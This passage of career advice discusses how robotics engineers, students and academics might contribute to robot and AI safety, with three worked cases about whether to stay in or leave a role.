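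Without waiting for such rules, a robotics engineer can ask in a design meeting whether the robot needs a second arm, a stronger motor or a permanent connection. Extra parts cost money, so the safer design will sometimes be cheaper.

Researchers should decide what to publish before they have results, because it's very hard to keep an exciting discovery quiet. Tests, accident reports and safety methods are usually worth sharing. General learning methods and model weights deserve more thought, and a researcher can ask a few informed people before releasing them. Academics, who depend on publishing, would do better to avoid projects they would later want to keep secret.

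Anyone who objects to weapons should ask about them before accepting a job, when an engineer has far more bargaining power than a year later. A general statement of values is less useful than a clear answer about which military customers the company has, whether it allows those customers to modify its robots, and whether employees can refuse to work on those contracts.

### Three worked cases

The student has no robotics career to give up and is attracted to the topic most likely to transfer to general AI. The best next step is probably a three-month project in robot safety, through a fellowship or with a willing academic. It would take 5% as long as a five-year PhD, and the student would learn whether they dislike safety research in general or only the kind they have tried. Adapting control theory to robot models would suit their skills well.

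If the project goes well, they could apply to a group that works on both robots and safety. If it doesn't, a PhD on helping robots adjust to worn parts or changing loads is a reasonable second choice, and much safer than one on a general theory of continual learning. They should reconsider if their method starts to work on software agents, or if they go two years without a serious conversation with anyone who worries about AI. They should also reconsider if AI starts producing the theory faster than they can learn it, because experience with hardware would then be worth more.

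A senior engineer at a humanoid company is hard to replace, so leaving might slow the company down a little. But an engineer who stays can influence designs that thousands of robots will share. If, for example, the engineer has a 20% chance of getting an independent cut-off switch into a model that will sell 50,000 units, staying would make 10,000 robots safer on average, which is hard to match from outside.

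The engineer should stay only if they can name a change of this kind and a date by which the company will agree to it. In the meantime, they can save money and get to know people in standards bodies, government and the new robot safety groups, all of which need someone who has shipped a real machine. They should leave if the company removes a protection to meet a launch date, accepts a contract for armed robots, or moves them to work on a general AI model. A less dramatic sign that they should leave is that the date passes with nothing changed and they find a good reason to wait another year.

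A surgical robotics academic has the least reason to move, because the work is specialised, patients may benefit, and switching to language model safety would waste years of knowledge about surgeons, tissue and regulators. If the academic wants to do more about AI risk, the same laboratory could study when a robot should continue and when it should hand control back to the surgeon. Cui and colleagues found that AI models make this decision badly, and an operating theatre is a good place to study it because a qualified person is already in the room.

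The academic should reconsider if the laboratory's grants start to pay for a general model that can control any robot, or if a method for learning from a few operations works just as well on other machines. The academic should also reconsider if trials keep showing that patients do no better with the robot than with an ordinary operation, because the benefit to patients is the main reason for staying.
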